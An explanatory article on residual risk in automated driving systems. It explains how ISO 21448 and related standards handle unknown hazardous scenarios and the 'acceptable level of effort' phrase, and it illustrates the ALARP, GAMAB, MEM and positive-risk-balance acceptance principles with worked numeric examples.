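# Residual risk and the "acceptable level of effort" in the safety assurance of automated driving

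## What is residual risk in automated driving, and why does some remain?

An automated driving system (ADS) is a set of sensors, computers and software that does all the driving for some or all of a trip. Its developers make it safer by repeatedly looking for situations in which it could hurt someone, changing the system, and testing it again. Residual risk is the risk that remains after their safety measures are in place. A vehicle that moves among other road users always carries some risk, so every release of an ADS onto public roads depends on a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

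SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both while a human driver watches the road. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, the system drives and watches the road, but a person in the vehicle must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system handles those situations without a person, typically by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. Both levels work only inside an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. Level 5 has no such limits.

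### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers who follow it grade safety requirements from A to D, and the grade determines how strict the safety measures must be.

An ADS can also hurt people when every part works as built. For example, an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake hard on an open highway. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers such cases. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance is inadequate.

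The shortfall is called a functional insufficiency. It may be a gap in the specification, as when the designers never listed an uncommon road sign and the system cannot process it, or a limit of performance, such as the short range of a sensor. An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when the vehicle meets a triggering condition, such as low sun. Foreseeable misuse can also be a trigger, for instance when a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car misses a stop sign. The standard does not cover cyberattacks or deliberate abuse of the system.

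The two kinds of danger require different evidence. Engineers can estimate how often a hardware component fails and work from that rate. An insufficiency has no failure rate, because it is always present. How often it leads to harm depends on how often the vehicle meets the triggering condition, and therefore on the roads, the weather and the behaviour of other people.

ISO 21448 is formally voluntary, but regulators rely on it, so its definitions matter beyond engineering. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in the standard. German rules on automated vehicles go further and accept compliance with it as proof that a safety assessment meets the state of the art.

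### What the standards mean by risk

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 share most of their vocabulary. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, so a crash that only dents a parked car causes no harm in this sense. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as driving too close to the vehicle in front. A hazardous event combines a hazard with circumstances in which it can lead to harm, as when the vehicle in front brakes sharply while the gap is too short. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

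*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) quotes the ISO 26262 definition of residual risk as "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures". Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Because the standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a system can be safe and still carry some risk. Developers have to show that the remaining risk is reasonable, but the definition does not require them to eliminate it.

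Measurement cannot determine the limit of reasonable risk, because the definition of reasonable risk refers to a society's moral views. Developers make the limit checkable by setting an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour of driving. They can choose the criterion using one of several established principles, such as reducing risk to as low a level as is reasonably practicable.

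An average rate is not enough. Betschinske and colleagues separate macroscopic risk, the average burden a technology places on society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario. A system might lower total road deaths and still regularly overlook motorcycles. Putze and colleagues report that ISO 21448 guards against this by requiring both that the residual risk be lower than the acceptance criterion and that no known scenario expose specific road users to unreasonable risk.

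Putze and colleagues also found that neither standard defines hazardous behaviour, even though ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". The diagrams in ISO 21448 show hazardous behaviour as the result of a functional insufficiency that a triggering condition has activated. Using this as a definition would be circular, because ISO defines both of those terms by their contribution to hazardous behaviour. SOTIF therefore has no clear meaning either, since its definition depends on hazards and functional insufficiencies.

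The proposed definitions start from harm, which is defined separately. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies can then be defined without circularity.

The gap may trouble engineers less in practice than in theory. ISO notes that an acceptance criterion can consist of physical parameters that define when a behaviour counts as hazardous, so a developer can set the threshold for each function. But because each developer sets its own threshold, two companies that report the same rate of hazardous behaviour may have counted different things. ISO could settle the matter in a new edition, for which it opened the study of a working draft on July 3, 2026.

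### Known and unknown scenarios

A scenario, in these standards, is a sequence of scenes on the road together with the actions and events that connect them. ISO 21448 divides all the scenarios that a system might meet along two lines: whether the developers know of them, and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the resulting four areas by number:

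| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developers** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown to the developers** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Steady driving on a dry, well-marked highway belongs in Area 1. Snow that hides the lane markings belongs in Area 2 until the developers have dealt with it. Area 3 holds scenarios that the team has neither thought of nor encountered and in which the system would behave dangerously. Area 4 holds unchecked scenarios that the system would handle without trouble, and the developers need not look for them.

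Safety work moves scenarios from one area to another, as Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) describe in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*. A test car on a public road encounters a combination of conditions that the team had not foreseen. The scenario is now known and hazardous, and engineers can vary it in simulation, for example by adding a car that cuts in. Once they have changed the system and shown that it handles the scenario, the scenario counts as known and not hazardous.

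Developers can count the scenarios in Area 2, but those in Area 3 are by definition unknown, so developers can only infer how many there are from how often new ones turn up. ISO's 2019 specification, the forerunner of ISO 21448, allowed for this by calling for developers to reduce unknown hazardous scenarios as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort".

### One round of the process

Putze and colleagues trace a chain from cause to harm using the example of an ADS-operated vehicle driving behind a truck with plates of ice on top. The same example can illustrate each of the nine clauses of activities in ISO 21448, which Betschinske and colleagues summarise.

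The round begins with specification and design, in which the developers write down what the system should do, where, and with which sensors. Suppose their highway system keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead and can swerve around objects that fall onto the road.

Next they identify hazards. For every hazardous behaviour they can think of, they ask whether people could generally control the outcome and whether it could injure anyone. They drop a behaviour only if each hazard it leads to is generally controllable or harmless. For example, following a truck too closely while ice falls off it is neither, so it stays on the list. They don't consider how often the situation arises at this stage. Putze and colleagues found no general justification in the standard for leaving out frequency or for reducing severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions, and they criticise both choices as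 a step back from the graded scheme in ISO 26262. The developers then set acceptance criteria for the residual risk from the hazards that stay on the list.

They then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The ice example contains two of each:

- The sensors can observe the load of a vehicle ahead only to a limited extent, which is a limit of performance. Ice lying on the truck is the triggering condition. The vehicle fails to increase its distance, and that omission is the hazardous behaviour. If the ice then falls, it may strike the vehicle and injure the passengers.
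- The specified manoeuvre for avoiding a falling load is inadequate, which is a gap in the specification. Ice in the act of falling is the triggering condition. The vehicle may swerve into the path of a car in the next lane, or swerve so violently that it rolls over or meets oncoming traffic.

The evasive manoeuvre in the second chain is a safety measure meant to protect people from falling loads, but it puts other people in danger. Reducing one risk often creates another, which is one reason the process is repeated.

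After the analysis, the developers decide whether the system can meet the acceptance criteria. If it cannot, they modify it. They might improve the sensors, lengthen the gap behind trucks in freezing weather, forbid a swerve unless the next lane is clear, or stop the system from operating in freezing weather. They then add the change to the specification and repeat the process, because the modified system may behave dangerously in situations that the original handled well.

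Once no further change seems necessary, the developers draw up a strategy for verification and validation. For each acceptance criterion, they choose test methods and validation targets, which are values they will use to argue that the criterion is met. For example, a target might be a set number of hours on the road without hazardous behaviour.

Testing has two parts. In the first, engineers check the known hazardous scenarios, testing sensing, planning and actuation separately and then the complete vehicle. For the ice case, they could drop panels from a truck on a test track and vary the size, speed and timing in simulation. In the second, they look for unknown hazardous scenarios, chiefly by exploring real roads and running fleets of test vehicles over long periods. They might learn that a loose tarpaulin confuses the sensors in a way that ice does not. The distance they need to drive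 is worked out statistically, and for an ADS it can be more than any fleet could cover.

The developers then review all the evidence, argue that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and recommend for or against release. After release they monitor the vehicles in service. ISO added the clause on this operating phase in 2022. According to Betschinske and colleagues, one of its purposes is to check whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate.

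### A count for one highway system

Becker, Brewer and Yount carried out such an analysis at the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They examined only two manoeuvres, keeping to a lane and changing lanes, for a generic Level 3 highway system with a camera, radar, satellite positioning and maps. They followed the preliminary specification *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which ISO had written mainly for Levels 1 and 2. They did the analysis on paper, without simulation or road tests.

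Becker and colleagues identified four hazards for the vehicle as a whole. It could leave its lane or the road, change into a lane where there was no room, stop partway through a lane change, or interfere with a more important safety system such as emergency braking. Because the person in a Level 3 vehicle may not be paying attention, they assumed that nobody would step in to prevent a crash. They therefore kept every hazardous event on their list.

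For the four hazards, they found 59 triggering events that stem from the system's limits. The camera accounts for 10, the radar for 6, positioning and maps for 4, and the software that interprets the data and plans the path for 35. The other 4 concern the system in general. In one event, the system has lost the lane markings and follows a car ahead that is swerving. They found another 22 related to misuse and human factors. In 12 of these the weak point was the interface, as when the system hands back control at the end of a countdown whether or not the driver is paying attention.

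They proposed 126 measures to counter these 81 events. Three restrict where the system may operate, for example by excluding reversible lanes without a barrier against oncoming traffic. Most of the others call for better detection or for checks between components. Many don't specify a key value, such as the distance at which the camera must detect an object, because it depends on the actual product.

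The totals reflect the method more than how dangerous the system is. Becker and colleagues had to choose a level of detail with little guidance from the 2019 specification. They split one camera event, the failure to see faint lane markings, into four narrower ones and left the list open. They also warned that an analysis was unlikely to capture every triggering event, especially as the descriptions became more specific.

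*Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a companion paper by Rau, Becker and Brewer, lists 200 variables that describe a road scene, from curves and guard rails to snow and aggressive drivers. These form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. Some of these combinations cannot occur, since a road is not both an interstate and a local street, but many can. A dangerous scenario may need three or four conditions at once. In one of the paper's examples, the vehicle is using a shoulder lane, snow covers the markings, and snow on the radar hides the guard rail that the system could otherwise have steered by.

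The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed also concluded from experience that developers were unlikely ever to remove all unknown hazardous scenarios, and that those left over would form part of the residual risk. Testing cannot guarantee that a team has found every such scenario. These opinions date from 2020, when the standard was still new, but the reason for them is the number of possible combinations, which better sensors do not reduce.

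### Where the remaining risk comes from

Putze and colleagues propose a formula that helps to locate the remainder. They consider one particular harm, such as injury from a falling plate of ice, and every known chain that leads to it. Each chain has a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E. The probability of the harm H then has an upper bound:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T)

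The probability of each chain is the product of four probabilities: that the vehicle meets the trigger, that it then behaves dangerously, that a hazardous event follows, and that someone is hurt. Adding up the chains gives an upper bound, because two chains can occur together and the sum then counts the overlap twice. In the ice example, at least two chains end in the same injury. The plate may hit the vehicle because the vehicle was following too closely or because the swerve failed.

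Some of the remaining risk comes from known scenarios, the terms of this sum. Developers can reduce a term by adding sensors or increasing the following distance, but it seldom reaches zero while the system still drives behind trucks in winter. At some point they stop reducing it and accept the small, known risk.

The sum leaves out some risk because the formula assumes that harm arises only through chains the developers have identified. A chain they have missed adds nothing to the calculated figure, however many people it injures. The calculation can therefore show that the known risk is low, but assessing the rest requires a different kind of evidence, gathered by exploring real roads.

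The figures that go into the sum can also be wrong. Putze and colleagues point out that the probability of driving behind a truck, for example, can't simply be taken from traffic statistics because it depends on the system. It rises if the ODD consists of traffic jams or if the route planner prefers highways. Crash records, a common source for comparisons with human drivers, also have gaps. Becker and colleagues found that US data did not separate the types of highway that matter for an ODD, grade the intensity of rain, or include minor crashes that nobody reported to the police.

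An error of this kind means that the people who approved the release accepted a different risk from the one they had in mind, although the vehicle itself is no more dangerous. Doubt about the evidence, as distinct from the risk itself, is called assurance uncertainty. If the estimate was too low, the developers may find out only when vehicles in service meet the trigger more often than they had calculated.

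## What does "an acceptable level of effort" mean in the standards?

The phrase comes from the overview chapter of the 2019 specification ISO/PAS 21448, which sets a separate goal for each area of scenarios. Developers should use technical measures to reduce the known hazardous scenarios (Area 2) "to an acceptably small level" and support that level statistically. If a known scenario still carries too much risk, they improve the function or restrict its use. ISO sets no such level for unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3). Developers should reduce these "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort" and move every hazardous scenario they detect into Area 2.

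ISO probably treated known and unknown scenarios differently because a team can test the known ones against a limit but cannot list the unknown ones. For unknown scenarios, ISO described the work to do rather than a required result.

The sentence about effort is not binding, because it appears in the overview chapter, which is guidance. The only binding parts of ISO's 2019 specification are eight short passages headed "Objectives". A company can claim compliance by listing these objectives and arguing that it has achieved them. The objective for unknown scenarios does not mention effort. It requires developers to show that the system causes no unreasonable level of risk in real-life use, with evidence that they have met the validation targets. A developer who stopped searching because the search had become expensive, without meeting the targets, could not claim compliance by citing the "acceptable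 level of effort".

### The white paper's wording

The phrase also appears in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on how regulators might approve aircraft, trains and cars that use machine learning. Its contributors came from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF. In the paragraph before it quotes the phrase, the paper describes the aim of ISO's specification as minimising unsafe scenarios "while keeping a reasonable level of availability of the system under design". Availability is the share of time or distance for which a system can provide its service.

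Only the words about effort are ISO's. The availability clause is the white paper's own and stands outside the quotation marks, but a quick reader could take both for the standard's text. ISO's list of goals contains no trade-off between safety and availability. The closest is the goal for Area 1, the known scenarios that the system handles safely. Developers should maximise or maintain this area, which "retains or improves safe functionality". One of the binding objectives also requires them to estimate how their safety measures affect the intended function. The availability clause has some basis, since a car that never moved would have no hazardous scenarios but also no useful function. But ISO did not set a reasonable level of availability in either place.

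The white paper places ISO's worked example on emergency braking in Annex C, but the example is in Annex B of the 2019 specification. It had moved to Annex C in the draft that ISO put to a vote in January 2021, two months before the white paper came out, so the white paper may be based partly on a later text.

The white paper also contains a different stopping rule. Delseny and colleagues write that developers may repeat the process until they judge the estimated residual risk acceptable. Under this rule, the level of risk determines when the work ends, regardless of how much effort it has taken.

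### What ISO changed in 2022

ISO replaced the specification with a full international standard in June 2022. Its clauses on scenarios and testing are the subject of a summary by Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, a project of Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen. Set beside the 2019 text, it shows these differences:

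| | ISO/PAS 21448:2019 | ISO 21448:2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal for known hazardous scenarios** | Shrink the area to an acceptably small level | Reduce the probability that they cause hazardous behaviour to an acceptable level |
| **Goal for unknown hazardous scenarios** | Shrink the area as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort | Reduce the probability that they cause hazardous behaviour "to an acceptable criterion" through an adequate test strategy |
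| **Meaning of an area's size** | The proportion of scenarios, and for Area 3 also "the risk of the unknown" | The number of scenarios, as distinct from their risk |
| **Binding objective for unknown scenarios** | Show that there is no unreasonable risk in real-life use and that the validation targets are met | Show with sufficient confidence that the residual risk meets the acceptance criteria |

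The new goal for unknown scenarios does not mention effort. Its wording is awkward, because a probability passes or fails a criterion, but the goal means that the probability must be low enough to pass. ISO also defined "acceptance criterion", which it had used in 2019 without a definition. The 2019 text had given a validation target as an example of one.

The 2022 edition corrects a weakness in how the size of an area was defined. Under the 2019 wording, a team could remove a thousand scenarios that lead to minor injuries, leave one in which the vehicle fails to see pedestrians at night, and report that Area 3 had shrunk. In the 2022 edition, an area's size also depends on the severity of the harm and the probability of each scenario.

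The word "effort" remains in the clause on planning tests. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that developers must define and justify "an appropriate development effort" for each test method they select, and can use data on how often scenarios occur in traffic to do so. Effort can also be a factor in the acceptance criterion, because ISO lets developers choose "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that weighs a risk against the cost of reducing it further.

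Other summaries of the process differ on where it ends. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes developers reducing known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable, and does not mention effort. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the 2022 method similarly, as work on the unknown scenarios that continues until no unreasonable risk is left. But a report from ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, gives the goal as bringing residual risk to "a reasonable minimum" (*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*).

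An acceptable level and a reasonable minimum can lead to different decisions. Suppose a system already meets its acceptance criterion, and one more month of test driving would probably expose another hazard at little cost. A developer aiming for an acceptable level can stop, but one aiming for a reasonable minimum should continue. The 2019 wording, "as much as possible", favoured continuing. When ISO dropped those words, it made the text stricter for developers who want to stop before reaching the criterion and more lenient for those who have reached it and could easily do more.

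### Three readings of "effort"

The 2019 phrase could mean a limit on searching for hazards, a limit on fixing hazards already found, or a claim that enough work is itself evidence of safety. The choice between these readings matters mainly when a team has worked hard and the risk is still high, or has done little and the risk is low.

A limit on the search for unknown scenarios fits the text best, because ISO applied the phrase to those scenarios and elsewhere in the specification used "effort" for the amount of testing. For example, unwanted emergency braking causes a rear-end crash only if another vehicle is following. Developers may take into account how often a vehicle is following, which reduces the effort needed to show that the braking is rare enough.

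Suppose a team drives a million kilometres on dry highways, finds nothing new and stops. ISO recommends also testing conditions such as snow thrown up by a snowplough, which can suddenly blind the sensors. If the system cannot cope with that, the risk in winter is high despite the long search. ISO guards against this by asking for a rationale that the test conditions represent the environment in which the system will operate. For a shuttle that moves at walking pace through a car park closed to pedestrians, a few weeks of searching may be enough, because even an undiscovered hazard could do little harm. In both cases the acceptable amount of searching depends on an estimate of the risk, so a limit on effort cannot replace that estimate.

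Under the specification, an "acceptable level of effort" does not limit how much must be done about known hazards. Once a team has found a hazardous scenario, it belongs to Area 2, where the goal is to reduce the risk to an acceptably small level. If a company spends two years improving a camera that still misses motorcycles at dusk, that effort does not make the hazard acceptable. If the company cannot improve the camera further, it can restrict the function, for instance by not letting the system drive at dusk.

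ISO's own example of emergency braking shows the opposite combination. Metal objects on the road can return a radar echo that the system mistakes for an obstacle. The engineers in the example limit the strength or duration of the braking, then deal with every known cause of false alarms except a moving drinks can. They leave that one alone because they assume that a moving can in front of the vehicle is very rare, and the cost of a repair is not part of their reasoning.

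There is some reason to treat work as evidence, since a thorough search that finds nothing suggests that little is left to find. One question on ISO's release checklist is whether the developers have completed sufficient verification and validation and met the acceptance criteria, so the work counts but is not enough on its own.

The specification's sketch of how a system typically develops shows why. The average distance between unintended behaviours rises as engineers remove faults, but it can drop again when they add a new function. Just after a large update, the team has done more work than ever before but may have a worse system. Conversely, a new emergency brake may differ little from its predecessor. ISO then allows shorter endurance runs, provided the developers justify reusing the earlier results, so the team can have good evidence with little new work. The important questions are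 what the tests revealed and whether the results still apply to the version the company wants to release.

### How other standards end risk reduction

The automotive standards apply ideas from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024), IEC 61508 sets out how to reduce risk explicitly to a reasonable level. Engineers work out how much risk the equipment poses, decide how much is acceptable, and specify safety functions to reduce the risk to that level. They also assess safety integrity, the probability that a safety function will work as required under the stated conditions.

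In a made-up example, an unprotected machine would injure someone once in 10 years, and the acceptable rate is once in 1,000 years. The safety functions must therefore cut the risk by a factor of 100. A guard that fails 1 time in 100, and otherwise prevents the injury, lowers the rate to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 injuries a year, which is just enough. Engineers can stop there, and others can check the calculation.

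ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, relies on prescribed measures instead. Engineers grade each hazardous event by its severity, how often the vehicle is in the situation, and how well people could control the outcome. Salem and colleagues point out that ISO states neither the acceptance criteria behind the grades nor how much risk the measures remove. Readers have to trust that a system developed this way carries no unreasonable risk.

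This comes close to treating effort as evidence of safety, and it led to general acceptance for conventional cars and driver assistance. One reason, according to Salem and colleagues, is that when a driver can overrule the system, the driver's own abilities serve as a reference for the accepted risk. An ADS lacks that reference, and engineers do not yet agree on which measures are sufficient for such a system.

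Salem and colleagues describe another weakness of the approach, drawing on safety engineer Fowler's work on railway and air traffic standards. Fowler found that such standards had focused more on the reliability of safety functions than on how much risk the functions remove. A function can work every time and still remove little risk, as with a pedestrian warning that always sounds, but only half a second before impact. IEC 61508 treats reliability and risk reduction separately, while ISO 26262 combines them in a single grade.

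UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Salem and colleagues report that it explicitly covers risk assessment. Developers identify potentially relevant hazards and log how far they have dealt with each one. They also calculate the probability of an incident across the whole chain of causes, and their confidence in that figure. Reporting confidence separately helps a reviewer distinguish a low-risk system from one whose risk is poorly measured. The log shows which known hazards remain open, but it cannot show that developers have identified every hazard.

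ISO has since published two more specialised documents, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) on the design and testing of a complete ADS. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) credits ISO/PAS 8800 with bringing needed clarity to assurance. ISO/TS 5083 succeeded a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, that defined safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under that definition, risk reduction can stop once risk reaches a certain level, but someone still has to decide what that level is.

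### Writing the exit condition out

Salem and colleagues designed the Risk Management Core to make this decision visible. It is a general procedure that developers can apply at several stages of a vehicle's life, with 13 requirements derived from existing standards. Developers must specify an accepted level of risk, estimate the probability and severity of harm from each hazardous event, and assess how much each safety measure reduces the risk and how likely it is to work.

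The condition for leaving the loop has two parts on one side:

R(specified behaviour) + R(deviations) < R(accepted)

The first term is the risk that remains when the vehicle does what its designers specified. A car that passes a row of parked vehicles at the specified speed may still hit a child who runs out from between them. The second term is the risk that arises when the vehicle departs from the specification, for example because it fails to detect the parked vehicles and does not slow down.

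Suppose the accepted level is 10 injuries per billion kilometres. If the specified behaviour accounts for 12, better sensors or computers will not be enough, because the vehicle would exceed the limit even if it always behaved as specified. The designers have to change the specified behaviour, perhaps by lowering the speed. If that cuts its contribution to 6, deviations from it may add just under 4. The designers could not tell from a statement about effort where to work next.

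Salem and colleagues leave the choice of the accepted level out of their framework because it involves negotiation within society. The formula's second term covers only the deviations that developers have identified, so it has the same gap as the sum of known chains that Putze and colleagues proposed. The unknown scenarios, for which ISO wrote the effort phrase, still need an estimate from testing.

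### How much should the standard prescribe?

The main criticism of ISO 21448 is that it has few binding requirements and does not make developers quantify the residual risk, since acceptance criteria can be qualitative. Like the 2019 version, the 2022 edition requires developers to achieve the objectives of each clause and document the proof, but much of the rest is advice. Salem and colleagues found no further requirements in the standard on how to represent risk, because on risk evaluation it mostly refers back to ISO 26262. The acceptance criteria in ISO 26262 are implicit, so a developer who follows the reference still does not learn how much risk is acceptable.

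The standards leave acceptance criteria open, but a 2022 EU regulation on automated vehicles requires each manufacturer to define its own, from which it derives its validation targets.

The criticism is weaker for unknown scenarios than for known ones. In Reichenbächer and colleagues' interpretation, developers have to show through statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low. A company could describe its overall criterion in words, but it is hard to see how it could show this without at least one number.

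There are also good reasons to leave much to the developer's judgement. ISO 21448 covers systems ranging from lane-keeping aids to vehicles with no driver, so a single limit or a fixed quota of test driving would suit few of them. For some functions, a physical comparison is more useful than a crash rate. For example, ISO suggests that developers can compare an unwanted steering correction with the push of a side wind that drivers are known to control. A quota in kilometres would also encourage developers to test on easy roads. A list of prescribed measures, as in ISO 26262, is suitable only if engineers already know which measures work, and for an ADS they mostly do not.

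BMW's first Level 3 system shows that a manufacturer can quantify risk under these rules. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how its developers combined designed experiments, field data and expert knowledge to estimate the uncertainties about hazardous scenarios and the system itself. The developers aimed for an acceptable risk with a positive balance, meaning that the system prevents more harm than it causes. But a less careful company could follow ISO 21448 with a qualitative criterion and a much weaker argument.

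The case for judgement justifies letting developers choose the method and the limit, but not letting them keep the limit vague. ISO could require every developer of an ADS to state the level of risk it accepts, its estimate of the actual risk and its confidence in that estimate, without prescribing any of the values. A reviewer could then dispute the limit or the estimate, which is hard to do when the developer claims only that its effort was acceptable.

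## How is an acceptable amount of risk chosen?

A developer that states how much risk it accepts must also justify the figure. ISO 21448 names four principles for doing so: as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), globally at least as good as an existing system (GAMAB or GAME, from the French), minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) and positive risk balance. The standard allows others, but Betschinske and colleagues know of only one other, "effectively no fleet incidents", which they credit to Stellet and colleagues.

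Each principle compares the system with something different, so a system can pass under one and fail under another. In an invented example, a manufacturer plans to sell 100,000 cars with an automated highway driving system. Each car will drive itself for 1,000 hours over its life, which makes 100 million hours for the fleet. The developers estimate that the system will cause 2 deaths in that time, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

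### As low as reasonably practicable

ALARP comes from British workplace safety law, and its meaning goes back to a mining accident in which a section of underground roadway collapsed and killed Mr Edwards. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a summary of case law, the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. His widow sued, and in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the Board had met its duties under the Coal Mines Act 1911.

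Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may omit a measure only if the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice, so that there is "a gross disproportion between them". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still relies on this judgment. Under ALARP, a company must therefore take a measure even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the reduction in risk.

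Suppose an extra radar would prevent one of the highway system's two expected deaths, and the developers value that benefit at €4 million. Whether they must fit the radar depends on its price:

- At €30 per car, the fleet costs €3 million to equip. This is less than the benefit, so they must fit it.
- At €80 per car, the cost is €8 million, twice the benefit. They should still fit it, because a factor of two is hardly gross.
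- At €1,000 per car, the cost is €100 million, or 25 times the benefit. They could probably leave it out.

HSE has no formula for when cost becomes grossly disproportionate to benefit. It believes the permissible ratio of cost to benefit should rise with the risk and reflect the chance of many people dying at once. That could matter for an ADS, because one faulty software update can affect every car in a fleet.

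HSE ignores a company's size and finances, so a start-up cannot use a shortage of money to justify omitting the radar. If the radar also saved the manufacturer €3 million in repairs, the sacrifice would fall from €8 million to €5 million. Lost output counts as a cost, for example when a guard slows down a machine, so a developer could presumably count the lost use of a system that shuts down in heavy rain. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

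Under ALARP, developers may stop reducing risk when every remaining measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. ALARP is the only one of the five principles that includes effort in its test, so it is the closest to the "acceptable level of effort" in ISO's 2019 specification. However, the test considers only future effort. A company that has already spent €500 million on safety cannot use that spending to justify leaving out an €80 radar that would prevent another death.

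The calculation also requires an estimate of how much risk a measure would remove, which developers can make for a radar but not easily for another year of searching for unknown scenarios. In practice, instead of calculating, HSE inspectors mostly compare a company's measures with established good practice, but ADS developers have less of it to rely on. A very dangerous system would pass the gross disproportion test if every improvement were expensive enough, so ALARP needs a separate upper limit on risk.

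### At least as good as an existing system

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon* and comes from French rail transport. It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable system already in use. Engineers may therefore accept more risk in one respect if they reduce it by at least as much in another.

The benchmark is the risk of the existing system. Suppose the manufacturer's previous highway system caused 1.5 deaths per 100 million hours. If the new system causes 2, it fails. The developers may stop once they reduce the rate to 1.5, even if a cheap improvement is still available. Each safer generation becomes the benchmark for the next.

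GAMAB is difficult to apply because developers must decide which existing system to compare against. If they choose human drivers, who in this example cause 6 deaths per 100 million hours on the same highways, the new system passes easily. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton, then director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, points out that one could equally regard an ADS as a fundamentally new technology that does not replace the driver. GAMAB would then offer no benchmark for the first system of its kind.

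### Minimum endogenous mortality

MEM comes from railway safety practice in Germany. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between about 5 and 15, which engineers traditionally put at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new technical system should not raise that rate noticeably. The usual limit is one twentieth of it, on the reasoning that a person may be exposed to as many as 20 such systems:

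2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year

Engineers convert this limit to an hourly rate by dividing it by the number of hours a person uses the system each year. For someone who travels 400 hours a year, the hourly limit is 10⁻⁵ ÷ 400 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The highway system, at 2 × 10⁻⁸, narrowly meets this limit.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 400 hours of use a year. A truck driver who spent 2,000 hours a year with the system would need a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹, which the system would exceed by a factor of four. At 100 hours a year, roughly the average for the invented car's owner over ten years, the limit rises to 10⁻⁷. MEM limits the risk to an individual, so developers also need to check the risk to people outside the car, such as a road worker who may spend 1,500 hours a year beside a highway while thousands of these cars drive past.

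Developers may stop reducing risk once the risk to the most exposed person is below the limit. They need no data on human drivers, which helps where crash records are poor. But the limit is the same whether the system saves many lives or none. The limit is also based on an old figure. Children in rich countries now die less often, so a recalculated limit would be stricter.

### Positive risk balance

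*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces positive risk balance to a 2017 report by an ethics commission of the German transport ministry. The commission considered licensing automated systems justifiable only if they were expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If they achieved that, it could accept residual risks that technology could not avoid. The German car industry has since made positive risk balance its main principle.

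BMW's version is in the account by Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. Its developers compare the system with human drivers separately for three levels: any injury, severe injury or death, and death alone. For each level, they require

k · λ(system) < λ(human)

where λ is the number of such events per hour and k is a safety factor greater than 1. In the paper's invented example, human drivers in traffic jams cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. The human rates per billion hours are therefore 900 for any injury, 150 for severe injury or death, and 10 for death.

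With a safety factor of 2, the system must stay below 450, 75 and 5. Suppose it reaches 300, 60 and 8. It has cut the number of people hurt by two thirds, but it fails because 8 deaths exceed the limit of 5. Because each level has its own limit, a developer cannot offset deaths with a large reduction in bruises.

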